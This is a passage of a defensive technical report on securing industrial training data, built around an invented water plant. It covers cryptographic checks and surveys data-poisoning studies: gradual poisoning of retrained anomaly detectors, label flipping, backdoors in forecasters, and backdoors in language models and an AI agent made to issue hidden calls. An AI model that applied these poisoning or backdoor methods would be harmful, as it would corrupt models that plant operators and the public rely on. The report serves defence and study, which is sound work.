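# Integrity, authentication and non-repudiation for training data and for the actions of learning systems in industry

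## Industrial data, learning systems and three security properties

Factories, power stations and water works run on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. OT includes sensors, pumps, valves and the industrial computers that connect them. Operators have long used OT measurements to run the plant, and engineers have consulted them when something has broken. Plants now also train machine-learning models on these measurements, and some of the models generate recommendations or requests to change the process. A learning system is software whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data.

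Ordinary control software follows a program that one engineer wrote and another can read and check. A learning system instead learns its behaviour from recorded data. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US and abroad, therefore states that anyone who can manipulate the data can also manipulate the model's logic.

Three security properties are relevant to that danger. Integrity concerns whether anyone has changed the data without permission. Authentication concerns whether a person, device or program is who or what it claims to be. Non-repudiation concerns evidence, particularly whether an outsider could later establish who requested an action if that party denied it.

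### One reading and where it goes

The example throughout is an invented water treatment plant. Its controllers read each of its 12 sensors once a second, which makes 12 × 86,400 = 1,036,800 readings a day and about 31 million in a 30-day month. The sensors measure quantities such as flow, acidity, cloudiness and the chlorine left in the treated water. A model sends requests to change the chemical dosing, and the staff retrain it every month on the accumulated readings.

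At 14:03:07, the water around the chlorine probe in the outlet pipe contains 0.82 milligrams of chlorine per litre. The probe converts this concentration into an electric current. Under a common industrial convention, 4 milliamperes represent the bottom of the measuring range and 20 the top, so a probe with a range of 0 to 5 milligrams per litre sends about 6.6 milliamperes down the wire. The signal is not yet digital, so no cryptographic check can be attached to it.

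The wire ends at a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives actuators in a fixed cycle. The PLC converts the current back into a number and compares it with a setpoint, the target value. If the two differ, it speeds up or slows down the dosing pump. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this circuit of sensor, controller and actuator a control loop. Such loops repeat at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes, and one loop may supply the setpoint of another.

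The PLC also sends the number to the control centre. There the historian, a database that stores the plant's measurements over time, adds a row with the time, the sensor name and the value. The row may already be wrong for ordinary reasons. *Artificial Intelligence in Industry 4.0* (Windmann, Schieseck and colleagues, 2024) reviews 55 sources on AI in industrial systems. It lists noise, missing values and incorrect timestamps among the usual defects of such data, and delays and faulty sensors as causes.

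Once a month an engineer exports the rows, removes the obviously broken ones, fills short gaps and saves the result as a training set. This step legitimately changes the data a great deal, so integrity must mean that nobody changes the data without permission. That requires someone to have written down which changes are allowed.

Training turns the file into a model, a set of numerical parameters. Nobody can locate the reading from 14:03:07 in the model. A check on the finished model file can show that it is the file training produced, but not whether the training readings were the ones the PLC sent.

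The model then runs on a server, receives live readings and sends a request for an action, such as raising the chlorine dose from 1.9 to 2.1 milligrams per litre. The PLC receives the request as a new setpoint and drives the actuator, in this case the pump. Some minutes later the outlet probe measures the effect, and the new values go into next month's training set. The model's actions therefore affect the data used to train the next model, and a single falsified reading can affect the water immediately through the control loop and again weeks later through the retrained model.

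### Where plants use machine learning today

Engineers often use the Purdue model to divide a plant into layers, from the equipment that touches the process up to the business offices. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the lead cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia, use it in joint guidance with seven other agencies to sort applications of AI in OT. This report adds the column for the water plant.

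| Level | Equipment | In the water plant | Typical uses of machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Chlorine probe, dosing pump | Source of data for training |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Dosing PLC | Small pre-trained models that spot local anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of a single process | Control-room screens | Early signs of equipment faults, with an alert to the operator |
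| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Historian | Predictive maintenance and recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Planning and purchasing | Language models and AI agents that work on exported data |

An AI agent is a learning system that starts actions itself, for example by calling other software. According to the agencies, agents and language models typically belong at the business levels, and predictive models belong closer to the machinery.

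Predictive maintenance is a relatively low-risk use of learning systems in industry. The model uses historian data to forecast bearing or generator failures, and a person decides what to do. In an example from CISA and ASD's ACSC, a plant wants to detect generator failures 30 days ahead, and the stated risk of a bad prediction is replacing equipment too early. The plant in the example must still protect the collected data in transit and in storage and log any access or change.

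Setpoint control is at the other end, where the model's output moves the process. *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*, a position paper from the International Society of Automation, dates the use of neural networks and fuzzy logic in control systems to the 1980s. The government agencies advise plants to limit active control without a human in the loop, because a problem can grow before an operator notices it. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The water plant is near the setpoint-control end. Its model cannot drive the pump directly, but its requests become setpoints that the PLC acts on.

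The two ends also differ in how data flow. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs that push data one way out of the OT network, so that the AI system never has a standing connection into it. This works for a maintenance model, but a dosing model also has to send requests back into the network, and the plant must guard that return path by other means.

It is hard to say how many plants have gone that far. Windmann and colleagues cite a 2023 Boston Consulting Group survey in which 89% of manufacturers called AI essential, 68% had begun to implement it, and only 16% of those had met their targets. Those figures are now three years old and out of date. Models still need regular retraining, as the review points out, because they lose accuracy as machines wear and operators change how they run them. Altered data can enter the training set at each retraining.

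### The properties told apart

Data loses its integrity when it is modified without authorisation. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft revision of the institute's main guideline on cryptographic keys, counts insertion, deletion and substitution as modifications. Deletion is the easiest to overlook. For example, someone with access to the historian might remove the records of the forty minutes in March when the outlet chlorine fell below its limit. Every remaining row would be genuine, but the dataset would have lost its integrity, and the model would train on data with no record of the fall. The draft also makes clear that an algorithm which "provides data integrity" only makes it possible to detect an unauthorised change. The plant needs access controls to prevent such changes and a backup to restore the lost data.

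NIST's draft distinguishes several kinds of authentication. Identity authentication lets someone into a service, as when an operator logs in at the control-room screen. Source authentication establishes who originated a message, as when the PLC checks that a dosing request came from the model server. The draft also uses the term "integrity authentication" for the integrity check. If a stranger connects a laptop to the plant network and sends made-up readings under the chlorine probe's name, that is a failure of source authentication. The readings were false when they were created, and nobody altered an existing record.

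Authorisation is the decision about what an authenticated party may do. The plant might let the model server request chlorine doses between 1.0 and 3.0 milligrams per litre and nothing else. If the server requests 6.0, or tries to switch off the high-chlorine alarm, the PLC should refuse even if the message is genuine and intact. A system can also authenticate a role instead of a person. If all the operators on a shift share one login, the system can establish that an operator changed the dose, but not which one. That is enough for authorisation, because every operator may change the dose.

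Finding that out depends on accountability, the ability to trace an action to the party that took it. For learning systems, CISA and ASD's ACSC ask for logs that identify the AI separately from ordinary users and machines. With a shared account, it would be hard to tell whether a dosing request came from the model or a person.

Non-repudiation requires more than accountability, because the evidence must let a third party establish who took an action despite a denial. Suppose the plant's log shows that at 02:14 one night in May, the dose setpoint was raised from 2.0 to 2.9 at the model server's request. The plant can trace the action, so it has accountability. Customers then complain about the taste of the water. The company that supplied the model denies that its software sent the request, and adds that the plant's own staff administer the log. The log entry cannot settle the dispute, since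 any administrator could have typed it. For non-repudiation, the plant needs evidence that it could not have fabricated itself.

Published definitions of non-repudiation differ. *The Applicability of ISO/IEC 25023 Measures to the Integration of Agents* (Karnouskos, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) examines how well an international standard's quality measures suit software agents connected to PLCs. It describes non-repudiation as the degree to which a system keeps a coherent, consistent and immutable log. The standard measures non-repudiation by the share of events that digital signatures or similar methods protect, and accountability by the completeness of audit trails and how long the system keeps its logs. The paper rates the non-repudiation measure a good fit, and the measure is sensible. But the description is too loose, because an immutable log preserves whatever someone wrote into it, including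 false entries.

NIST's draft warns that non-repudiation in key management differs from non-repudiation in law. Cryptography can supply evidence of where a message came from, but a court will also weigh other factors.

### Two meanings of data integrity

This report has so far used "integrity" in a narrow sense, to mean unchanged except with permission. Guidance on AI has also adopted a much wider sense from ODNI's *The Intelligence Community Data Management Lexicon* (2022), a glossary from the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The glossary defines integrity as the extent to which data deserve trust, judged by their "provenance, pedigree, lineage" and by whether they obey every business rule about how they relate to other data. For data in movement, it uses roughly the narrow sense, a verifiable absence of unexpected changes by a person or a machine.

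Provenance describes where data came from and who has held them since. Lineage is the data's path from their source to their present location, including any alterations, in enough detail to reproduce the path. Pedigree records assessments of the data's quality and the processing steps that produced the data.

The same file can have integrity in the narrow sense and lack it in the wide sense. Suppose a contractor gives the water plant a year of dosing records from "a comparable site", and the plant fingerprints the file on arrival. If the fingerprint still matches a year later, the file's integrity since arrival is perfect in the narrow sense. It is poor in the wide sense, because nobody knows which site the records came from or what the contractor did to them. Separately, a file can break business rules. A day's file should hold 86,400 readings from each sensor, with timestamps in order,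 so a file with 85,000 from the chlorine probe breaks that rule even if a loose cable caused the gap.

NSA's sheet quotes the wide definition of integrity in a footnote to its advice to use checksums and cryptographic hashes to verify that nobody has altered the data in storage or transmission. These tools cover only the narrow part of that definition. The sheet covers provenance in a separate recommendation, which calls for a signed, append-only record of where data came from and how they changed. A plant manager who reads only the integrity recommendation could conclude that a matching hash makes data trustworthy in every respect the footnote lists. Using "integrity" only for the narrow sense, and "provenance" or "data quality" for the rest, avoids that mistake.

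Neither sense guarantees that a reading is true. If a film of bacteria grows over the chlorine probe, the probe may report 0.82 milligrams when the water holds 0.3. That reading still comes from a known probe, travels unchanged through a documented path and breaks no rule. The intelligence lexicon rightly treats accuracy, the closeness of a value to the real thing it describes, as a separate dimension of data quality.

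### Hashes, authentication codes, signatures and certificates

Four cryptographic tools do most of the work of enforcing these properties.

A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from data in such a way that finding different data with the same value is infeasible. If each reading takes 16 bytes, the water plant produces about 16.6 megabytes of readings a day, which the widely used hash function SHA-256 reduces to 32 bytes. Changing the last digit of one reading produces a completely different hash. According to NIST, finding any two inputs with the same SHA-256 value takes about 2<sup>128</sup> computations on average, and finding a second input that matches a given file is even harder.

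A hash involves no secret, so an attacker who edits a file can compute a new hash and replace the old one. A hash therefore protects data from an attacker only if the plant stores it where the attacker cannot write, or protects it with a key. Simple checksums are weaker still. NIST's draft explains that the common CRC-32 checksum is good at catching transmission noise, but that particular changes to a message alter it predictably, so a skilled attacker can craft a false message that passes. The NSA's sheet mentions checksums and hashes together, although only hashes can protect against deliberate changes.

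A message authentication code (MAC) adds the missing secret. It is a check value made and verified with the same secret key. Suppose the PLC and the historian share a key *K*. For each message *m*, the PLC computes *t* = MAC(*K*, *m*) and sends *m* and *t*. The historian recomputes MAC(*K*, *m*) and accepts the message only if the result equals *t*. An attacker on the network who changes *m* cannot produce the matching *t* without *K*. The historian also gets source authentication, because only it and the PLC hold *K*, and it did not produce the *t* it received.

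Suppose the operator of the historian brings *m* and *t* to an outside investigator as proof that the PLC sent the message. The investigator obtains *K*, recomputes the code and finds that it matches. It would also match if someone at the historian had invented *m* and computed *t* with the same key. The probability of a valid code is 1 in both cases, so the match gives the investigator no reason to prefer either account. A MAC therefore provides integrity and lets the two key holders authenticate each other's messages, but it cannot provide non-repudiation towards anyone else. Stronger algorithms or longer keys would not help, because both parties would still share the key.

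Under NIST's draft, a MAC authenticates the source only if each pair of parties has its own key, known to nobody else. If an installer loads one key into all 12 sensors and the PLC to save time, a valid code shows only that one of the 13 devices made it.

A digital signature avoids the need for a shared key. The signer makes the check value with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. In practice, the signer first hashes the data and then signs the hash. If the model server had signed the 02:14 request with a private key under the supplier's sole control, the plant could have verified the signature but could not have produced it. To support its denial, the supplier would then have to explain how somebody else came to use the key. The key could have been stolen, for example, so the signature is strong evidence but not conclusive.

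To rely on a signature, the verifier must also know whose public key it is using. A certificate is a signed statement that binds a public key to a named person, device or program. A certification authority issues it after a registration authority has checked the applicant's identity. To verify a signed request, the PLC obtains the model server's certificate, checks the authority's signature on it and uses the public key in it to check the signature on the request. The result is only as reliable as the initial identity check and the owner's protection of the private key. Where the owner is a device or a program, NIST's draft requires a human sponsor who is responsible for managing its key, so the model server at the water plant needs a named sponsor even if it signs requests on its own.

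Signatures need more resources than MACs, including storage. A signature under a common current scheme takes 64 bytes, so signing every reading separately would add about 66 megabytes a day to 16.6 megabytes of data. One of the new schemes designed to withstand quantum computers uses 2,420-byte signatures, which would add 2.5 gigabytes a day. Signing one hash of the whole day's file adds almost nothing by comparison, but it leaves the readings unsigned until the day is over. Plants can reasonably use MACs for live readings and signatures for stored files and requests for action.

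### Why industry differs from office computing

Offices have used all four tools for decades. Plants have been slower, and mostly for good reasons.

Age is one of them. NIST's OT guide puts the usual life of office equipment at three to five years and that of OT components at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer. A PLC installed in 2012 may well still be running dosing pumps. Many older systems lack encryption, error logging or even passwords, and may not have the spare memory or computing power to add them. Plant engineers may also not be free to add them, since some vendors withdraw support from customers who install third-party security software without approval. Long service lives are a problem for new equipment too. NIST expects future quantum computers to defeat the signature schemes now in general use, so a controller bought this year that cannot change its signature algorithm could still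 be in service when its signatures are no longer secure. The NSA sheet recommends quantum-resistant signatures for training data.

Security checks must also fit the timing of the process they protect. A control loop that repeats every few milliseconds cannot wait two seconds for a server to check a signature, as an e-mail can. In OT, an irregular delay can do as much harm as a long one, and in a plant that controls turbines or fast machinery, a check that takes too long is itself a fault. The water plant can tolerate longer delays because chlorine levels change over minutes and its sensors report once a second.

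Availability and safety requirements reverse some security practices that are normal in offices. Many industrial processes run continuously, and their operators plan outages days or weeks ahead, so they often cannot reboot a device to install a security update. NIST's OT guide ranks integrity and availability ahead of confidentiality, with safety above all three, and states that "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." For example, an operator who has to stop a chlorine overdose should not have to find a smart card first. This is a legitimate argument for a shared control-room login, but a shared login also makes it impossible to establish later who changed the dose. International standards for industrial security, especially the IEC 62443 series, are meant to reconcile such demands. NIST is also revising its guide and asked for comments in January in its *Pre-Draft Call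 for Comments* (2026).

The conflict is sharpest when a check fails. When TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, detects an altered message, it ends the connection and the user reloads the page. The dosing PLC can't recover that way. If it discards every chlorine reading whose MAC does not match, an attacker who can only garble messages, or even a faulty cable, can leave it without readings. Accepting those readings would make the MAC pointless. The engineers have to decide in advance what the controller should do without a trustworthy reading, for instance hold the last safe dose for a few minutes and then call a person.

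## What altered training data does to industrial models

Training searches for the parameters that minimize a model's errors on its training data. An altered row counts as much as a genuine one, so it changes the resulting parameters. Data poisoning is changing or adding training data to change what a model learns. If engineers train a model only once, the attacker has to act before training, and the effect lasts as long as the model does. If they retrain it every month, as at the water plant, the attacker gets a new opportunity each month and can build on earlier changes.

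Someone can alter the readings in training data, for instance by raising chlorine values in the historian. Many models also learn from labels, the answers attached to the readings, such as "this pump failed within 30 days". An attacker can change the labels without altering the readings. Training data can also be wrong without an attacker, for example when staff label a week with a stuck valve as normal operation.

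Much of the experimental work on industrial data concerns anomaly detectors, models that learn what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm when new readings depart from it. The attacker usually aims to make a planned attack look normal to the detector.

### Two studies of a retrained detector

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested a detector built on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a short stretch of readings into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the readings from them. After training on normal operation, it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly. The detector raises an alarm when the difference between a reading and its reconstruction exceeds a threshold.

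The data came from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a scaled-down treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The public dataset holds 51 sensor and actuator values for every second of seven normal days and four days with 36 staged attacks. The attacker in the study controls one sensor, whose false values reach both the PLC and the detector. The attacker knows everything about the detector, including its parameters and retraining schedule. Only data that raise no alarm go into retraining, so the attacker has to change the signal in small steps. One algorithm moves the false signal halfway towards the planned attack and takes a smaller step whenever an alarm sounds. A slower algorithm, back-gradient optimisation, works backwards through training to calculate which change in the data would most help the attack.

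None of the ten attacks got past the detector at full size. Most set the sensor far outside its usual range. In one, the false tank level reached 1.814 on a scale where 1.0 was the highest value in training. When Kravchik and Shabtai shrank the attacks, four got past, but one of those needed no poisoning because the detector already missed the smaller version. Adding two related sensors to the model then stopped three of the four, and lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 stopped the other.

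*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021), a follow-up with the same attacker, two algorithms and type of detector, reported different results. It tested seven attacks on water-level sensors. When the detector examined two time steps at once, the simple algorithm succeeded on all seven, using between 1 and 11 poisoning samples. With 30 time steps, it succeeded on six, using 5 to 39 samples. Each sample is a whole stretch of false signal, so even one takes some time to deliver.

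The difference in results seems to come mainly from the targets. The 2020 study started from the attack values in the SWaT recordings. The later one simulated the attacks by applying similar manipulations to normal data, and shifted no value by more than the width of the sensor's normal range. It also left out three attacks on pressure and flow sensors. Extra sensors can't explain the change, since the later detectors modelled three or four signals each and the attacks still worked. The scaling and training procedure also differed, and neither study varied these factors one at a time, so this explanation is a plausible guess. The results suggest that an attacker can train such a detector to accept moderately false values more easily than extreme ones.

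Kravchik and colleagues also tested defences. On SWaT, they could lower the threshold to 0.05 without causing false alarms, and using longer stretches of data lowered the detection score by only 2–4%. Running two detectors in parallel, one on short stretches and one on long, worked better than using either alone. On an artificial signal, the attacker needed 62 samples to get past both, compared with 8 and 5 for the single detectors.

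Both studies used recorded or artificial data and assumed an attacker with complete knowledge. There was often more poisoned data than original training data, and the researchers considered their algorithms too slow to use in real time. The experiments show that the attack is possible, but provide little evidence of how often anyone could carry it out in a running plant.

### Eleven detectors and a contaminated archive

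Plants also build detectors from stored data, which people can access without touching a sensor. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, contaminated the SWaT training data in August 2026 and compared 11 detectors. After cleaning, the data had 449,919 rows of 44 values each, and 12.14% of the rows came from attacks. They trained the detectors only on normal rows.

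The attacker in these tests knows which values the detector uses and roughly how the plant trains it, but not its parameters, and can tamper only with the training data. In "random injection", the attacker adds attack rows to the archive as if they were normal. The same thing can happen by accident when an engineer forgets to remove an attack from an export. "Similarity-targeted injection" uses the attack rows closest to the average normal row. "Feature noise" adds small random errors to genuine rows, typically 15% of each sensor's own standard deviation. The poisoned rows amounted to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training rows, and each test ran with three random seeds.

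The table shows the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The last column shows the largest drop in F1 under any contamination.

| Detector | What it measures | F1, clean data | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction error over 30 time steps | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Density compared with 20 neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 |
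| Angle-based detection | Angles to 10 neighbours | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error of one row | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training row | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around the data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal components | Fit to the main directions of variation | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram score | Rarity of each value taken separately | 0.771 | 0.007 |
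| Cluster-based factor | Distance to one of eight clusters | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Ease of separating a row by random splits | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a trimmed centre | 0.726 | 0.126 |

The detectors that did best on clean data were among the worst on contaminated data. With 1% random injection, the nearest-neighbour detector's score fell from 0.848 to about 0.335, and the LSTM autoencoder's from 0.881 to about 0.440. By the paper's figures, 1% is roughly 2,770 rows, or 46 minutes at one row a second. In the water plant's 30-day file, it would be about seven hours.

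The nearest-neighbour detector collapsed because it measures the distance from a new row to the fifth-nearest training row, so five copies of an attack in the archive are enough to make that attack look familiar. Principal components summarise the whole dataset, so 1% of the rows has little effect on the summary. The isolation forest's performance did not drop, but it missed 42% of attack rows even with clean training data, while the local outlier factor missed 14%. Ozbek and colleagues favour principal components and the one-class SVM as a compromise between stability and detection.

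The size of the falls should be treated with some caution. For ten of the detectors, the rows were split at random between training and testing, so an injected row may come from the same attack as a test row, perhaps one second earlier. The experiment therefore measures how well a detector recognises an attack already in its archive, and detection of a new kind of attack might fall less. The measured falls could also be too small, because the authors set every alarm threshold on clean, correctly labelled data, which a plant with a contaminated archive may not have, and their attacker did not optimise the poison against any detector.

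Feature noise had almost no effect. Random errors tend to cancel out, but the paper warns that the result does not extend to coordinated or lasting errors. The gradual attacks in the earlier studies push every false reading in the same direction.

### Why alarm-free data can still move a model

Retraining only on data that raised no alarm is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the alarm compares each new batch with the current model, which earlier batches have already shaped.

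Suppose a detector has learned the normal water level in a tank and tolerates 2 cm of deviation. An attacker who controls the level sensor adds 2 cm to every reading for a month. No alarm sounds, the readings go into the training set, and the retrained model treats the raised level as normal. The next month, the attacker adds another 2 cm. The tolerance limits the shift to 2 cm per round but does not limit the total. A 20 cm shift therefore takes at least 10 rounds, or ten months with monthly retraining. If each training set is half old data and half new, the learned level moves 1 cm per round and the same shift takes 20 rounds.

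Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out the general case for a very simple detector. It averages its *n* training points and accepts any new point within a radius *r* of that average. The attacker's best move is to place each false point exactly on the edge of the accepted region, on the side towards his target. Let *D* be the resulting shift, measured in radii, after *i* false points. Three results follow, depending on what the detector keeps and how much the attacker controls:

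- If the training window has a fixed size and each new point displaces old data, *D* = *i*/*n*.
- If the detector keeps all data for ever, *D* is at most ln(1 + *i*/*n*).
- If the window is fixed but the attacker supplies only a share *ν* of the new points, the expected *D* never exceeds *ν*/(1 − *ν*).

In the tank, 20 cm is 10 radii. With a fixed window, the attacker needs 10*n* false points, or ten training sets, which matches the ten months above. If the plant keeps all its data, the attacker needs about 22,000 training sets, or about 1,800 years of monthly files. But a model that retains all its data also can't adapt as a pump wears.

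Limiting the attacker's share of the data can constrain him even more. With 5% of the points, he can move the average by only 0.053 radii, about a millimetre, however long he tries. To move it 10 radii, he would need 91%. But a hijacked level sensor supplies all the readings on its own channel, so this limit protects the tank only if other, independent measurements feed the same estimate. The limit also assumes that the detector keeps accepting the genuine points. Once the accepted region has moved far enough to exclude some of them, the attacker's share of the accepted data grows. Kloft and Laskov propose to stop retraining and restore a safe version when false alarms exceed a low preset rate.

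In another test, on real web traffic with a fixed window of 250 points, the attacker had to overwrite at most 35% of the original points to hide attacks from 20 classes.

A plant can make gradual tampering harder by comparing each new training set with a fixed reference as well as with last month's model. It could, for example, limit the total change since staff last measured the tank by hand. Normal wear also adds up, so the readings will eventually reach the limit even without an attacker, and staff will have to measure the tank again.

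A falsified record can also persist if the plant keeps it for reuse. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) examines a network detector that stores old examples and replays them at every update to avoid forgetting them. One corrupted example in that store affects every later update.

### Altered labels and honest mistakes

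Labels often come from different people and software than the readings do. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) lists realistic ways an attacker could alter labels, such as through a compromised labelling tool or an employee of a data provider who is allowed to edit the label fields but not the measurements. At the water plant, a contractor could mark failing pumps as healthy in the maintenance records. Every vibration reading would still match its hash, and the model would learn to classify the signs of failure as normal.

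*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) describes an attack that changes only labels to install a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model behave normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. The attack identifies the examples that would move the model most towards the backdoor and relabels only those, leaving the images unchanged. In one test with 1,500 changed labels, 1,297 were on pictures of trucks and the rest were on other classes, so a defender who checked only the truck class would have missed about 200. The test used photographs, and the results may differ for sensor data. A plant's integrity checks have to cover labels as well as readings.

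Accidental contamination is common even in the datasets that researchers use to compare detectors. *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026) reports anomalies in the training data of 122 of the 259 series in a well-known Yahoo collection.

SWaT has its own problems. According to *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021), SWaT's creators labelled rows as "attack" from the moment they launched each attack, although the process could take a while to react. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) found one attack whose labelled start and end match no event in the official list. *Position* (2024), a critique of anomaly detection research, advises against using SWaT as a benchmark, though it relies partly on a personal communication. All the water-treatment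 experiments above used SWaT, so their exact scores matter less than the large differences between detectors.

Accidental contamination of training data may do the most harm when it resembles what the detector should later catch. That would explain the different results in two papers. *IMPACT* (2026) moved some test anomalies into the training data, at rates of 2% to 10%, and reports that ordinary detectors then missed more anomalies of a similar kind because they took them for normal. *COMET* (2026) describes a detector that stayed robust on four of five datasets when 5% to 25% of the training time steps contained artificial anomalies. Those anomalies were scattered and of four different types, and the test data were unchanged. If this explanation is right, repeated instances of one fault in a plant's archive would do more harm than the same number of unrelated glitches.

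Automatic cleaning offers some help. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes training points that stand out early in training, without needing to know how many points are bad. A plant would still want an engineer to review the deletions, because a rare but legitimate operation, such as a yearly tank cleaning, may also stand out.

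### Forecasts and controllers

A poisoned detector stays silent when it should raise an alarm. Models that forecast or control can cause damage more directly.

Many maintenance and quality models use regression, which predicts a number, such as the days until a bearing fails. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) considers an attacker who weighs damage against the risk of discovery, because a plant that notices altered data may discard the whole training set. The paper reports that this attack gets past existing defences, and it proposes a new defence that reduces the harm.

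Forecasting models can also carry backdoors. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) describes attacks on forecasters such as those that predict power consumption. The victim trains a model on a poisoned outside dataset. The model forecasts well until a trigger pattern appears in its recent input, then outputs a pattern the attacker chose. *Mind the Intention* (2026) extends this research to forecasts that guide the operation of power distribution networks. *TimeGuard* (2026) calls one such attack unrealistic because the attacker must control every input variable, and in practice those variables come from many separate sources.

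*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) shows how altered measurements can lead an engineer to design a controller that destabilizes the plant. Without touching the running plant, the attacker changes the recorded measurements so that they describe a different but believable system. The engineer then designs a controller that would work well for that system.

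In a simplified example of chlorine dosing, one extra unit of dose raises the chlorine by one unit, but the altered records show a rise of only 0.4. A controller trained on these records and designed to correct the whole error in one step will change the dose by 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times the right amount. An error of +0.10 milligrams per litre becomes 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15, then +0.225, then about −0.34, growing by 50% with each correction. All the live readings and the controller's requests are still genuine.

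Clean data from outside the altered set can limit the damage. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) assumes that some sensors are protected and that the plant later collects measurements free of attack. The method uses these measurements to learn how the unprotected sensors depend on the protected ones, then reconstructs the original records and identifies the changes. The proof covers linear systems whose behaviour stays constant, a condition that a plant subject to wear meets only approximately. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) uses a small set of verified examples to reduce the weight of suspicious records when training a controller on a large archive. Both methods need some data that the operator has good reason to trust.

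### How little poison large models need

A few hundred altered documents can change how a language model behaves, even though such models train on far more data than any plant collects. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They found that 100 documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

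Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, followed the same pattern. The number of poisoned examples mattered most, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They did not test whether backdoors from the initial training survive the safety training that commercial models later receive.

The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor can be nearly constant without being small. *SilentCall* (2026) planted a backdoor in an AI agent that made it issue hidden calls to other software. In 161 fine-tuning runs, the backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, or with 750 when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. Clean examples did not prevent the backdoor, and they helped to hide it by teaching the agent to behave normally when the trigger was absent.

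Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (*Homeopathic Learning*, 2026) found that some poisoned examples fail on their own but produce a reliable backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The poisoned examples alone leave it unclear which feature should trigger the bad behaviour, and the clean ones isolate that feature. Checking records one at a time can therefore underestimate the effect of the whole dataset on a model.

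Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share *ε* of their training data grew. The loss of quality was roughly *Cε<sup>a</sup>*, where *C* and *a* depend on the model and the length of training. For the attacks in these studies, the overall loss of quality therefore depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, while whether a hidden trigger takes hold depends on the number of poisoned examples.

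These findings apply most directly to a plant's own language models. If the water company fine-tunes an assistant on maintenance reports, a few hundred or a thousand planted reports could be enough to corrupt it, and adding more clean reports would not help.

The results for language models carry over less well to models of sensor data. In Kravchik and Shabtai's experiments, the amount of poisoned data needed grew almost in proportion to the training set rather than staying constant. Their attack was meant to shift what the model treats as normal, though, and a backdoor in a forecaster might behave more like one in a language model. It would be unwise to rely on any fixed percentage as safe, because one per cent was enough to ruin several detectors in August's comparison.

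### Which property would block which route

The same poisoned data can reach a training set in several ways, and which protection helps depends on the route. Kravchik and Shabtai's attacker may send false data down the cable from another device or reprogram the genuine sensor. Both methods would produce identical training rows, but authentication could reveal only the foreign device, and only if the sensor's signal is digital.

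In the table, "integrity" means a check that starts before the attacker's change and covers the altered part. Signing the data set can provide this check. "Authentication" assumes the plant also rejects data from anyone without permission. "Neither" means the data can pass both checks and still mislead the model.

| Route into the training data | Example at the water plant | Property that would block it | Related experiment or analysis |
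|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters readings in storage or on the network | An intruder raises old chlorine values in the historian | Integrity | Ozbek and colleagues |
| Someone alters only the labels | An intruder marks failed pumps as healthy | Integrity | *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* |
| A foreign device sends readings under a sensor's name | A laptop on the plant network imitates the level sensor | Authentication | Kravchik and colleagues |
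| An outsider adds new records | A stranger uploads false maintenance reports | Authentication | Souly and colleagues |
| The genuine sensor reports false values | A reprogrammed level sensor adds 2 cm a month | Neither | Kravchik and Shabtai |
| An authorised person enters false labels | A contractor hides pump failures | Neither | *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* |
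| A supplier delivers data that already contain poison | The records from "a comparable site" hide a trigger | Neither | *Beyond Immediate Activation* |
| Staff include a bad period by mistake | A week with a stuck valve counts as normal | Neither | Ozbek and colleagues |

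## What standards and laws require

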